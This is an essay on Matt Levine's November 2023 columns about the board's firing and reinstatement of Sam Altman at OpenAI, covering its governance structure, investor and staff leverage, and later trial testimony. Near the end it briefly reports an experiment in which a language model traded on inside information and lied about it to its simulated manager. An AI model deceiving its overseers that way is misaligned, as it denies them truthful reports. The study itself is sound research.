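# Matt Levine's November 2023 columns on the firing and return of Sam Altman

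## OpenAI's structure, the five days and Levine's columns

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had fired him were set to leave. Matt Levine, who writes the finance column and newsletter Money Stuff for Bloomberg Opinion, covered the events as they happened and repeatedly asked who controlled OpenAI. He argued that the nonprofit board had the legal power to fire Altman, but that the investors and employees it depended on could make the decision impossible to sustain. By the end of the month, Levine (2023) wrote in *The Robots Will Insider Trade* that investors hardly needed a board seat if they had "a practical veto over the board's biggest decisions".

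Levine approached the story as a deal lawyer would, by asking who held which rights in OpenAI. The biography printed with his *Trade the News, Then Publish It* (2023), a column from the start of November, says he clerked at a federal appeals court, worked in mergers and acquisitions at the law firm Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, and was an investment banker at Goldman Sachs.

His answer depends on the difference between formal and practical control. Formal control is the legal right to make a decision, such as appointing directors or dismissing the chief executive. Practical control is the ability to get a decision made or reversed by giving or withholding what the organisation needs. In an ordinary company, shareholders usually have both because they provide the money and elect the board, but OpenAI's founders had deliberately separated the two.

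### The structure in November 2023

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Musk left the board in February 2018 and stopped funding the lab, according to *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, an article in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and talented staff, and had created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money.

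By November 2023 the group had four layers. dragonwriter, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, copied them from OpenAI's website at the time, and TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the same chain as it still stood in September 2025:

1. OpenAI Inc., the nonprofit, sat at the top. It was a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, and its board governed everything beneath it.
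2. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a manager entity through which it exercised that control.
3. The manager entity controlled a holding company, in which the nonprofit, employees and outside investors had stakes.
4. The holding company was the majority owner of OpenAI Global LLC, the for-profit company that did most of the actual work. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in it.

Authority ran down this chain from the charity's board, regardless of who owned the larger share of the profits. Employees with equity and venture capital firms such as Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global had a claim on the company's earnings but no vote on its directors. Shareholders in a conventional company can vote out a board they think has blundered. OpenAI's investors had no such right, as Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*.

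They had agreed to this in writing. OpenAI put a large purple box at the start of its investment paperwork to warn investors and employees that the mission came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. The for-profit company's operating agreement, which Stratechery quotes, put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit and added that the company might never make one. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a legal commentary on the affair, quotes another line of the agreement, which advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

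OpenAI's 2019 rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. In November 2023, according to OpenAI (2023), the independent directors held no equity. They therefore had no stake in the company to influence their judgement, but they would also lose nothing personally if its value collapsed, while nearly everyone they would have to deal with that week stood to lose a great deal.

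Microsoft was the extreme case, having committed about $13 billion without a seat on the board. Karen Brenner of NYU's Stern School of Business told Confino how unusual it was for a venture that needed so much capital to give its funders no control or oversight. But OpenAI depended on Microsoft. It ran on Microsoft's computers, and much of the promised money, part of it in credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, had not yet been paid out. Microsoft also had a perpetual licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, including source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The licence excluded artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of work, but if OpenAI's researchers moved to Microsoft, they could keep working with much of the same technology.

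The for-profit company also capped each investor's return at a multiple of the investment, agreed in advance, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first round of investors and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

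A cap that high makes no difference to an ordinary success, since a return of ten or twenty times the stake is already very good for a venture investor. It matters only if the company becomes one of the most profitable in history, which OpenAI's founders were planning for. They wrote in 2019 that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. Levine applied the cap to such a success in a hypothetical that the programmer Willison (2023) copied onto his blog on 20 November. OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, and its board sends the investors a cheque for their capped return and says goodbye. The investors wail but have no legal recourse, because they accepted those terms.

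This structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI converted the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone with a stake in the company now owns ordinary stock, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the corporation's directors.

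### From the firing to the return

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board before the crisis, leaving six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who was president of the company and chairman of the board; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

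Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman. Brockman, though chairman, did not know about the meeting beforehand. OpenAI's bylaws allowed this, since a majority of directors could remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three.

The board announced on Friday 17 November that it had fired Altman. The only reason it gave was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the directors in exercising their responsibilities. It offered no examples, and fuller explanations came out only later. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman and said he would stay on in his job, but he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported. Satya Nadella,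 Microsoft's chief executive, learned of the decision about a minute before it became public.

Over the weekend investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return. Murati, the board's choice as interim chief executive, tried to rehire him and Brockman. On Sunday 19 November the directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days, according to Axios' *How tensions over profitability at OpenAI turned into a full-blown crisis* (2023).

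Shortly before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Stratechery remarked that one could now argue Microsoft had acquired OpenAI for nothing, which was premature because almost nobody had moved yet. But OpenAI's employees now had somewhere to go, and the licence meant they could take their work with them.

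On Monday 20 November, employees threatened in an open letter to the board to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. Confino reported that evening that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed; a later count was 745 of 770. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days before, also signed. Read's *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* quotes the message he had posted early that morning: "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." The same day, Nadella widened Microsoft's offer, telling Bloomberg that anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI would be welcome.

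The employees also had a share sale at stake. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital had been about to buy existing shares from employees in a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. In *OpenAI: Nonprofit governance*, Levine pointed out how odd it was that some people who worked for a charity earned millions of dollars a year and were about to cash in equity as well. After the firing, several investors said loudly that they would write their holdings down to zero. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit*, which reprints the opening of a later Levine column, includes his summary of the swing from $86 billion to apparently nothing within days. The sale eventually went through, at a valuation of $80 billion or more according to a 2024 New York Times report carried by securitiex, a Substack newsletter.

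Negotiations resumed on Tuesday 21 November and produced an agreement that night, which OpenAI announced on the 22nd, as DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) records. Altman would return as chief executive under a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, formerly co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing and was the only director to stay on from the old board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. Altman and Brockman did not regain theirs, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events that led to his firing. The employees therefore got the chief executive they wanted and most of the changes they sought to the board.

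The formal announcement followed on 29 November, in messages to the staff from Altman and Taylor. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. He also thanked Microsoft's executives for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the effort to return had failed. Microsoft's job offer had given one side of the negotiation that fallback. Taylor promised a larger board, stronger governance and an independent review. In December, a committee of Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale for the review.

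Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the board. According to NDTV, Microsoft's representative could attend board meetings and see confidential information but could not vote, even on the choice of directors. Nadella had learned of Altman's firing a minute before the public did, and the seat would give him earlier notice of any future dismissal. The investors formally gained little else, since a charity's board still governed the company and no investor had a vote on it.

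### The columns

Levine wrote about these events while they were still moving, so the date of each column matters to what he could have known. Four carry the argument:

- **20 November, "Who Controls OpenAI?"** Levine compares the legal structure with the practical one, using two charts. The employee letter was out and Altman appeared to be going to Microsoft.
- **21 November, on nonprofit governance.** Under the heading "OpenAI: Nonprofit governance", Levine treats the revolt as a quarrel between a charity's board and its staff. He wrote it before the agreement on Altman's return.
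- **27 November, "OpenAI Is Still an $86 Billion Nonprofit".** With Altman's return settled, Levine asks what the company should now be worth, and whether the crisis had made it a riskier investment or a safer one.
- **29 November, "The Robots Will Insider Trade".** The title refers to an experiment in which a language model traded on inside information and lied about it. Further down, Levine turns to the new board and argues that investors' interests would constrain it even without a representative in the room.

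## Levine's case that money and staff outweighed the board's legal power

Levine opened his column of 20 November with two organisation charts under the heading "Who Controls OpenAI?". In a comment on Jason Kottke's blog soon afterwards, a reader called Donny described the first as a fairly standard corporate chart and said the annotations on the second made "the actual relationship clear". The joke needed both charts because Levine never disputed the legal position, but thought it left out most of what would decide the week's outcome.

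Aspan (2023), in *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, quoted the core of Levine's argument. The board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, Levine wrote, "But they have the money". He accepted that the directors could go on running OpenAI for ever "as a technical matter of controlling the relevant legal entities", but asked, if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

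The directors could hire and fire the chief executive and, through that person, decide what OpenAI built and sold. Those powers are very useful in a company with several hundred AI researchers and the computers they need, but of little use without them. In *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, Levine (2025) later described the group using what he called his "dumb simple model", in which a nonprofit controls OpenAI and a for-profit company employs the staff, raises the money, and builds and sells the models. So the nonprofit had the authority, but it could pursue its mission only through people and funds that the for-profit company had to keep attracting.

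Levine distinguishes between formal and practical control, which he calls "governance rights" and "the money". Aspan took him to mean that Microsoft's $13 billion had given it implicit control of OpenAI. But in the sentences Aspan quoted, Levine said that the board's control might become pointless, not that it had passed to Microsoft. On 20 November he was also still writing about a possibility, since nearly all the staff had threatened to leave but almost nobody had gone.

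### The capped-return hypothetical

In his hypothetical about the investors' capped return, from the same column, Levine imagines the legal structure working exactly as written. In the passage Willison copied, OpenAI has a "new CEO" and the nonprofit board is still in charge, so the firing has evidently stuck. After the board sends the investors their cheque and says goodbye, its superintelligence solves everyone's problems, nobody needs Microsoft products, and capitalism ends.

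The ending is a joke, but the contracts did allow the board to write investors that cheque. Levine's imaginary board pays the capped return in full, but it could even have kept spending the money on research. The operating agreement, as Stratechery quotes it, left the for-profit company free to put any or all of its cash flow into research "without any obligation to the Members", meaning the investors and others who held stakes in it.

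The cheque might also have been enormous. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's survey of AI and the law, calculates that a hundredfold return on Microsoft's $13 billion would be $1.3 trillion. That is an upper limit, since OpenAI expected to set lower multiples after its first round. Still, a return close to that would have been one of the best in the history of investing. In Levine's story, the investors would lose any claim on the far larger value above the cap, and they would have no vote with which to object.

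Few people had taken this possibility seriously. Levine wrote on 21 November that for a few years before the firing, "nobody really thought of OpenAI as a nonprofit". They saw it as a technology startup that would make its investors and employees rich. He was exaggerating a little, since Microsoft clearly knew about the nonprofit and was happy to advertise it. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, praised the arrangement at a conference in Paris on 10 November. In a dig at Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, Smith asked whether people would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company "entirely controlled by one human being". A week later the nonprofit's board fired Altman, and an investor told Fortune (2023) anonymously that OpenAI's backers had not been informed. They had known the board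 had this power but had not expected the board to use it.

The hypothetical also shows when formal control would be enough. The board dismisses the investors after OpenAI has built its superintelligence, when the company no longer has to raise money and presumably needs its researchers much less. In November 2023 OpenAI had not built a superintelligence and still needed both money and researchers, so the same legal rights were much less useful to the directors.

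### Control without a board seat

On 27 November, after Altman had reached a deal to return, Levine drew on what had happened to conclude that Microsoft did not need a board seat to "tell OpenAI's board what to do". Robert Weissman, president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the line in *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*.

The sentence overstates Microsoft's control over the board that week. The board did not consult Microsoft's executives before the firing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft’s answer to OpenAI inquiry* (2023). Nadella then played a key part, along with other investors, in forcing the directors to reverse their decision. The newspaper concluded that the affair showed both Microsoft's lack of control and its influence. If Microsoft could have told the board what to do, it would have stopped the firing on the Thursday,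 but it found out on the Friday and spent the weekend helping to undo it.

Levine put the point better two days later, in response to a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI's enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or the other investors. Reuters followed the report, and Meyer (2023) summarised it in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*. The news might have looked like a victory for the nonprofit, since the investors were still not getting a vote even after a crisis caused by their lack of one.

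Investors had no representatives on either the old board or the new one, but Levine thought this mattered less than what the directors had learned. The old board had been "fundamentally unpredictable to investors", who could not rule out that it would fire Altman. He expected the new one to be "a bit more constrained by the investors' interests". He imagined the new directors reasoning that if they were "too nonprofit-y", the company would "vanish in a puff of smoke", and that this would be bad. In his view, the investors did not exactly need a seat because they had a "practical veto" over the board's biggest decisions.

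"Veto" fits the evidence much better than "tell", because someone with a veto can block a decision but cannot make one. Microsoft and the other investors had shown that they could help reverse the dismissal of a popular chief executive, but not that they could choose his successor, set the research budget or order the release of a model. Levine was also right to confine the veto to the board's biggest decisions, since hundreds of employees are unlikely to threaten to resign because the directors have postponed a product by a month.

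The veto would also work without anyone using it again. The new directors had watched their predecessors lose their seats, so they could guess how investors and staff would respond to another such decision, and might drop the idea before a vote. This is plausible, but it makes Levine's claim hard to test, because outsiders may have no decision to examine if directors abandon a plan for fear of the reaction.

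On this account, a board seat would have given Microsoft little except information and one vote among several. The Los Angeles Times reported that, after Altman's return, Microsoft executives debated whether taking a seat was wise. The company ended up with a non-voting observer's place, which OpenAI announced on the day of Levine's column.

### Future funding and the power to leave

Investors in an ordinary company can get rid of a board by voting against the directors, suing them or selling their shares to a bidder who will replace them. Fear of such a bidder is central to a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies to AI companies. In the theory, a bidder promises shareholders more profit if the company drops its social aims. Small shareholders each sell because they reason that their own shares will not decide the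 outcome. Directors who want to keep their jobs therefore drop the social aims before any bidder arrives.

Under the structure OpenAI's founders chose, nobody could buy the charity, because it had no shares. Investors also could not sue its directors for neglecting the mission, since in general only fellow directors and the state attorney general can bring such a case against a nonprofit's board. The only pressure left was from things OpenAI needed but the directors could not command. Levine names two, future funding and the staff.

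OpenAI already had the money its investors had paid in and did not owe them a return on it, so their only leverage was future funding. Training large models takes a continuing supply of computing, which OpenAI got from Microsoft, and Microsoft had yet to hand over much of what it had promised. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers. The directors could refuse every request Microsoft made, but their authority over OpenAI did not give them another source of computing. They would also have had to find new investors, who would have just seen what had happened to the existing ones.

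Microsoft could not use this power freely either. It was a customer of OpenAI as well as an investor and had built OpenAI's models into its own products, as Stratechery points out, so switching off the servers would have hurt Microsoft too. Its share price had already fallen on the news of the firing. The journalist Charlie Warzel, quoted by Kottke, wrote that Microsoft used its investment, much of it reportedly in computing power, as leverage to reopen negotiations. The threat to hire Altman and his colleagues was safer to carry out, because Microsoft would gain the researchers and already had a licence to the technology.

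Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to leave far stronger. OpenAI's directors controlled its legal entities, but they could not make anyone turn up for work. A researcher who resigns alone in protest gives up a good job and changes little, so each has a reason to wait for others to go first. The employee letter largely solved that problem by showing everyone how many colleagues had signed. Microsoft also reduced what employees stood to lose by leaving. According to a CNBC report of 21 November, which Weissman cites, one of its executives said that OpenAI's employees could join on the same pay. The directors then had to consider that nearly the whole workforce might leave at once for a rival employer.

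Levine observed on 21 November that a nonprofit can usually replace its directors more easily than its staff. At many charities the directors are also large donors or fundraisers, so losing them would at least cost money. He noted that OpenAI's directors were neither, and that its researchers and computers could keep working without them.

The tender offer also made pressure from investors and staff reinforce each other. Venture firms including Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had invested by buying shares from employees, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. The money in such a sale goes to the employees who sell, not to OpenAI. When investors threatened to pull out of the planned sale, they were therefore threatening the employees' savings more than OpenAI's budget, which gave employees a strong reason to pressure the board. The sale that eventually closed in February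 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people and companies that have a large share in future profits, as investors do, and also supply something the business cannot run without. OpenAI's founders had guarded against shareholders, but then gave equity to employees and Microsoft, who had much more leverage than ordinary shareholders. This supports Levine's diagnosis and also improves on it, because "the money" makes the investors sound like a single group with the same leverage. A venture firm that had bought a few employees' shares had little hold over the board by itself, while Microsoft could supply or withhold computing and hire the staff. The chapter also suggests, as explicit speculation, that the directors may have misjudged how much power the staff and Microsoft had.

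A charity can sometimes control a large business. Aspan, drawing on the Axios writer Felix Salmon, gives the clothing company Patagonia and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk as examples of businesses whose profits pay for a nonprofit's work. OpenAI, by contrast, needed billions of dollars from outside before it had the profits to manage alone. Levine's argument applies to a board that depends on outside money, and it would be much weaker if OpenAI could ever fund itself.

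### The limit of the claim

Levine's argument was consistent with the board having real legal power. The directors fired Altman, the dismissal took effect, and they twice named a replacement. No court or regulator overruled them, and no investor had the right to. Altman could return only because the directors agreed to it, and they won concessions in exchange. Microsoft and the staff would have had no reason to spend five days bargaining with them if they had no real authority.

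Levine argues that the directors had two options by Monday 20 November. They could stand by the firing and probably lose most of the staff, along with much of the money and computing power OpenAI was counting on, or they could take Altman back on whatever terms they could get. Their legal rights were the same in both cases, so those rights could not settle the choice. It depended on whether an almost empty OpenAI under their control would serve the mission better than a working one under Altman.

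That would be an easy question for most boards, which is why the threat is so effective, but it was harder for this one. Levine wrote on 29 November that the old directors had been saying the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, and had "almost meant it". If they had fully meant it, the practical veto would have failed. They could have let the employees go to Microsoft and kept control of whatever was left, and the investors would have had no legal way to stop them.

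## The board's case and the staff's case, as Levine set them out

In his column of 21 November, Levine asked readers to ignore the $86 billion startup for a moment and look only at the nonprofit above it. He admitted that this was "arguably a silly way to look at the situation", but it let him explain why sensible directors and employees could want opposite things. Directors of a charity might have a good reason to say they could accept the startup's destruction, even though it sounds reckless.

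### Mission and staff in an ordinary charity

A charity's staff pursues its mission under the supervision of a board of directors. The directors have no shareholders above them, and Levine wondered whether they answered to anything except their own consciences.

Levine thought that a charity's employees often care more about its mission than its directors do, since they work on it all day, while directors tend to have other jobs and attend occasional meetings. But employees also have rent and student loans to pay, so they have a stronger interest in the conditions of the job too. Directors are usually comfortable and have nothing personal at stake, so they can think about the mission alone.

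Levine gives the example of a charity that feeds the homeless and has to decide whether to spend an extra dollar of donations on food or on staff pay. He says the staff might choose the pay and the board the food, but he doesn't assume that they would. Economists use the term "agency costs" for what an organisation loses when the people it hires pursue their own interests instead of its goals. Part of a board's job is to keep those costs down.

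His second example comes from the journalist Ryan Grim, who wrote in 2022 about disputes inside progressive advocacy groups after the killing of George Floyd. Leaders complained that employees were presenting ordinary workplace grievances as matters of social justice. Employees believed that managers were exploiting their commitment to the cause to get away with mistreating them.

OpenAI's employees made a similar accusation in their letter, which *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* reproduces. They accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees" and repeated the senior managers' view that the board's resignation would serve the mission best. Levine puts the board on the side of the mission and the staff on the side of their jobs, which is a little too simple, because the employees believed, or at least wrote, that they were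 defending the mission too.

### A mission with a condition

OpenAI's mission was to build safe and beneficial AGI, which Levine paraphrased as "build AI, but not too much of it, or too quickly, or too commercially". He called the mission conditional: OpenAI should build the technology if it is safe, but must stop, and perhaps destroy what it has made, if it turns out to be unsafe. A charity for the homeless, by contrast, rarely has a reason to stop feeding people.

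This condition makes hiring difficult. To build AGI first, OpenAI needs talented, driven researchers, who will probably be more enthusiastic about AI than the mission calls for. It could instead hire people who are very nervous about AGI, but they probably would not build it first. On the board's behalf, Levine answered that OpenAI should hire the enthusiasts and watch them closely.

Someone must then be able to decide that the work has become too dangerous, and the researchers are badly placed to do so because they would be condemning their own work. Levine thought they would be "too conflicted to destroy it", so the decision had to fall to the board. The directors' distance from the laboratory, usually a handicap, was an advantage here because the independent directors had no research of their own to protect and no equity to lose.

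Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published by Casey Newton on 20 November, gives some reasons to think OpenAI needed such a check. It cites a report in The Atlantic that OpenAI released ChatGPT more because it feared a rival, Anthropic, was about to release a chatbot than because it was confident ChatGPT would benefit society. Altman was also seeking billions of dollars for a separate AI chip company, which might have sped up the development that OpenAI's board was supposed to keep cautious. Both reports describe the commercial pressure that a board without shares was meant to resist, though neither shows that OpenAI had built anything unsafe.

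OpenAI's employees treated one remark as proof that the directors were unfit. They wrote in their letter that the directors had told senior managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Levine responded "Yes!" and wrote that a board whose company has made a dangerous AI should erase the software and torch the offices. A board that could never consider doing this would be useless as a safeguard.

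Levine accepted the remark only in principle and added that the directors might be wrong about the facts. No director had publicly claimed that OpenAI had built a dangerous system. Platformer reported that Shear, their new chief executive, had already posted that they did not remove Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Levine's argument therefore shows that the directors could legitimately destroy the company in some circumstances, but not that they faced those circumstances in November 2023.

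Toner later defended the principle herself in a December interview with the Wall Street Journal, which *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) summarises. She said that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned her during the crisis that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties, her legal obligations as a director, if she did not resign immediately. She called this an intimidation tactic and insisted that even the company's collapse might "align with the mission".

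At an ordinary company, the lawyer would have had an easy argument, because directors who wreck the business have usually failed the people they serve. But Toner's main duty was to the charity's mission, so the company's collapse mattered mainly for how it would affect that mission.

Toner told the Journal that the directors had fired Altman to make OpenAI stronger, and did not say that they wanted the company to collapse. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision concerned "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. Her explanation was that they could not properly oversee Altman, while the case Levine made for them was that they worried the technology was too dangerous.

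The two arguments are connected, because a board cannot judge whether OpenAI's work is safe unless it knows what the work is. Toner testified in 2026 that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto 2026). Directors who learn of a product when the public does cannot delay its release. A chief executive who withheld such information would therefore undermine the board as a safeguard, even if every product so far had been harmless.

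A reader on the investors' forum Mutual Fund Observer made a similar objection to Levine's column. The reader, who had a background in nonprofits, thought the contrast between staff and board was not quite right, because a board is legally responsible for keeping the organisation honest and playing that down invites misconduct. This view is closer to Toner's account than to Levine's picture of anxious outsiders, and it would apply equally to the charity that feeds the homeless.

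### The staff's case and Levine's bet

Levine also imagined the crisis from the point of view of a researcher who is excited to do cutting-edge work and succeeds, only for the board to say that the work is too advanced. To the staff, he wrote, the directors were mainly people who worried about AI safety and did not work at OpenAI. In their view, the board was meddling in research and internal relationships that it did not really understand. He conceded that such meddling is more or less what a nonprofit board is for, but thought the staff could reasonably be annoyed by it.

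The complaint about outsiders did not apply to Sutskever, but he had joined the staff's side by Monday, which left three part-time directors against nearly everyone who worked at the company. Employees had seen far more than those three of how Altman ran OpenAI day to day, but they knew less about whether he was honest with the board, since most of them had never attended its meetings.

Employees had also been given little explanation for the firing. The day after it, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. Platformer concluded that such statements had all but exonerated Altman, and that the directors' silence had let him become the hero of the story. Employees who heard that the company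 might collapse over a failure of communication could think the board had lost its judgement without being greedy or careless about AI.

The employees also stood to lose the planned share sale. In Levine's version, the board tells them that the mission requires it to "zero your equity and cut off our own future funding". He said this might be very noble of the directors but was rough on the staff.

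The directors could reply that employees with a stake accepted this risk when they signed the partnership agreement, as *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* points out. So the board broke no promise by putting the mission ahead of the employees' shares. But people who sign such an agreement can still expect a good explanation before they lose money, and OpenAI's employees did not get one.

The employees' financial stake also makes the letter harder to interpret, because an employee who thought the directors were right about Altman still had a strong reason to sign. The number of signatures shows how badly the staff wanted the decision reversed, but not how many signed because they trusted Altman and how many signed to protect a share sale. Many presumably had both motives.

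Levine leaned slightly towards the staff because of their expertise. He described a choice between employees who "know what they're talking about but also kinda like building AI" and directors who were more sceptical outsiders, and guessed that he would bet on the employees. Expertise in AI would settle a dispute about whether the technology was safe, but Toner wrote nine days later that the board had not been trying to slow the work. Expertise in AI is much less help in deciding whether Altman had misled his directors.

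His other reason was practical. If the directors' job was to prevent a rogue AI, he wrote, destroying OpenAI was unlikely to do it, because competitors would "gleefully hire the staff". Microsoft had already offered to hire them, and its licence might have let it keep using OpenAI's code even if the directors had deleted it. The researchers would probably have carried on with much the same work at a company whose directors answered to shareholders.

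Any AI company with a competitor could use this objection to explain why stopping would be pointless, and then the condition in OpenAI's mission would never apply. The objection would also be weaker if OpenAI had built a dangerous system that nobody else could soon reproduce, since destroying it would at least gain time. But nobody had publicly shown that OpenAI had such a system in November 2023, and its staff could move to another employer, so Levine was probably right that closing the company would have done little for safety.

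### Altman as a misaligned AI

By 29 November the news was that safety had not caused the dispute. In a passage from his podcast transcribed in New Savanna's *The OpenAI Affair and the Nature of Business* (2023), the journalist Ezra Klein said he had heard this from both sides and had finally come to believe it. Answering Klein on the board's motives, Levine insisted that it was still a fight about AI safety, "just a metaphorical" one. He apologised for repeating the joke but said events kept making it sharper.

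In the joke, the directors see Altman as a safety researcher might see a powerful AI. He is smarter than they are and could outmanoeuvre them. He has done nothing wrong so far, but they do not understand how his mind works and cannot predict what he will do as his capabilities grow. So they decide to shut him down before he becomes too powerful. The joke draws on the worry about misalignment, that an AI will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Levine suggested that people who spend their days managing both growing AIs and Sam Altman "might get confused about which is which". Perhaps, he added, Altman would turn the old directors into paper clips, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paper clips uses up the whole world to do it.

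The comparison works best as a description of supervision. Part-time directors had to oversee someone who knew much more about the company than they did. They relied on him for a lot of their information, so they could not easily tell whether his reports were true. Directors who act early have little proof and look paranoid, but if they wait for proof, they may no longer be able to act. OpenAI's board did try to remove Altman, and the attempt failed within five days.

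The same column opens with an insider-trading experiment in which researchers at Apollo Research could read a model's private reasoning and compare it with the lie it told its simulated manager. OpenAI's directors had no such record of Altman's thoughts. The closest thing they had was a set of screenshots. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalls that one or more of the independent directors had asked him to collect them.

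The joke also omits that Altman came back because employees and investors pressed for it, not because he outwitted the board. They could have refused, whereas a safety researcher who worries about a powerful AI usually has in mind a system that could escape control even if nearly everyone wanted to stop it.

The larger omission is the board's stated reason for the firing. Levine's imaginary directors think that Altman has "done nothing wrong so far" and fire him for what he might do later. The real directors said he had not been consistently candid with them, which is an accusation about past conduct. They gave no examples, so it was easy in November 2023 to suspect a vaguer fear behind the accusation. Toner later said that all four directors who voted for the firing had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them (Fortune, 2024). Any company's board can dismiss a chief executive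 for that reason.

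## Whether later evidence supports Levine's conclusion

Levine wrote his November columns without knowing what evidence the directors had collected against Altman or why Sutskever had changed sides. Much of this came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its executives of putting profit ahead of the founding mission went to trial in California. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whose account of November 2023 was right. But by then several of the people involved had given their accounts under oath.

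### Outside pressure and the board's own conduct

Levine argues that the board lost because it depended on people and money it did not control. The rival view is that the directors caused their own defeat by refusing to explain the firing and then losing the support of Sutskever, the only OpenAI employee among the four directors who fired Altman.

The testimony makes their silence look stranger, because they could have said a good deal. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman and put it in a 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He had also talked with Murati "for a long time" about removing Altman. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that his memo to the board accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Toner told the court that the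 firing had "no one single cause" but resulted from a pattern that included Altman's resistance to the board's oversight. Murati, whom the directors made interim chief executive, testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Altman denied the accusation, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal.

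The law firm WilmerHale, which finished its outside review in March 2024, found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the firing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). That fits the reason the directors gave at the time. But the firm also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers weighed the evidence. The two directors who chose the firm had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back.

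The review separates trust from safety more sharply than Sutskever did. The Star reported that he said in court that Altman's conduct would not help OpenAI achieve "any grand goal", and that he counted safe AGI among those goals. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that he and others had compiled material for the board alleging that Altman misrepresented facts to the directors, particularly about safety.

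A fuller explanation might have helped the board. According to Wired's report *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's supposed lack of candour, and he called the firing "amateur city". Employees had heard only of a breakdown in communication. Some of them might not have signed the letter if they had read Sutskever's 52 pages, and the directors could have resisted 300 signatures much more easily than 745. The board had also fired Altman without a lasting replacement ready. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alex Wang, reportedly turned the job down before Shear took it.

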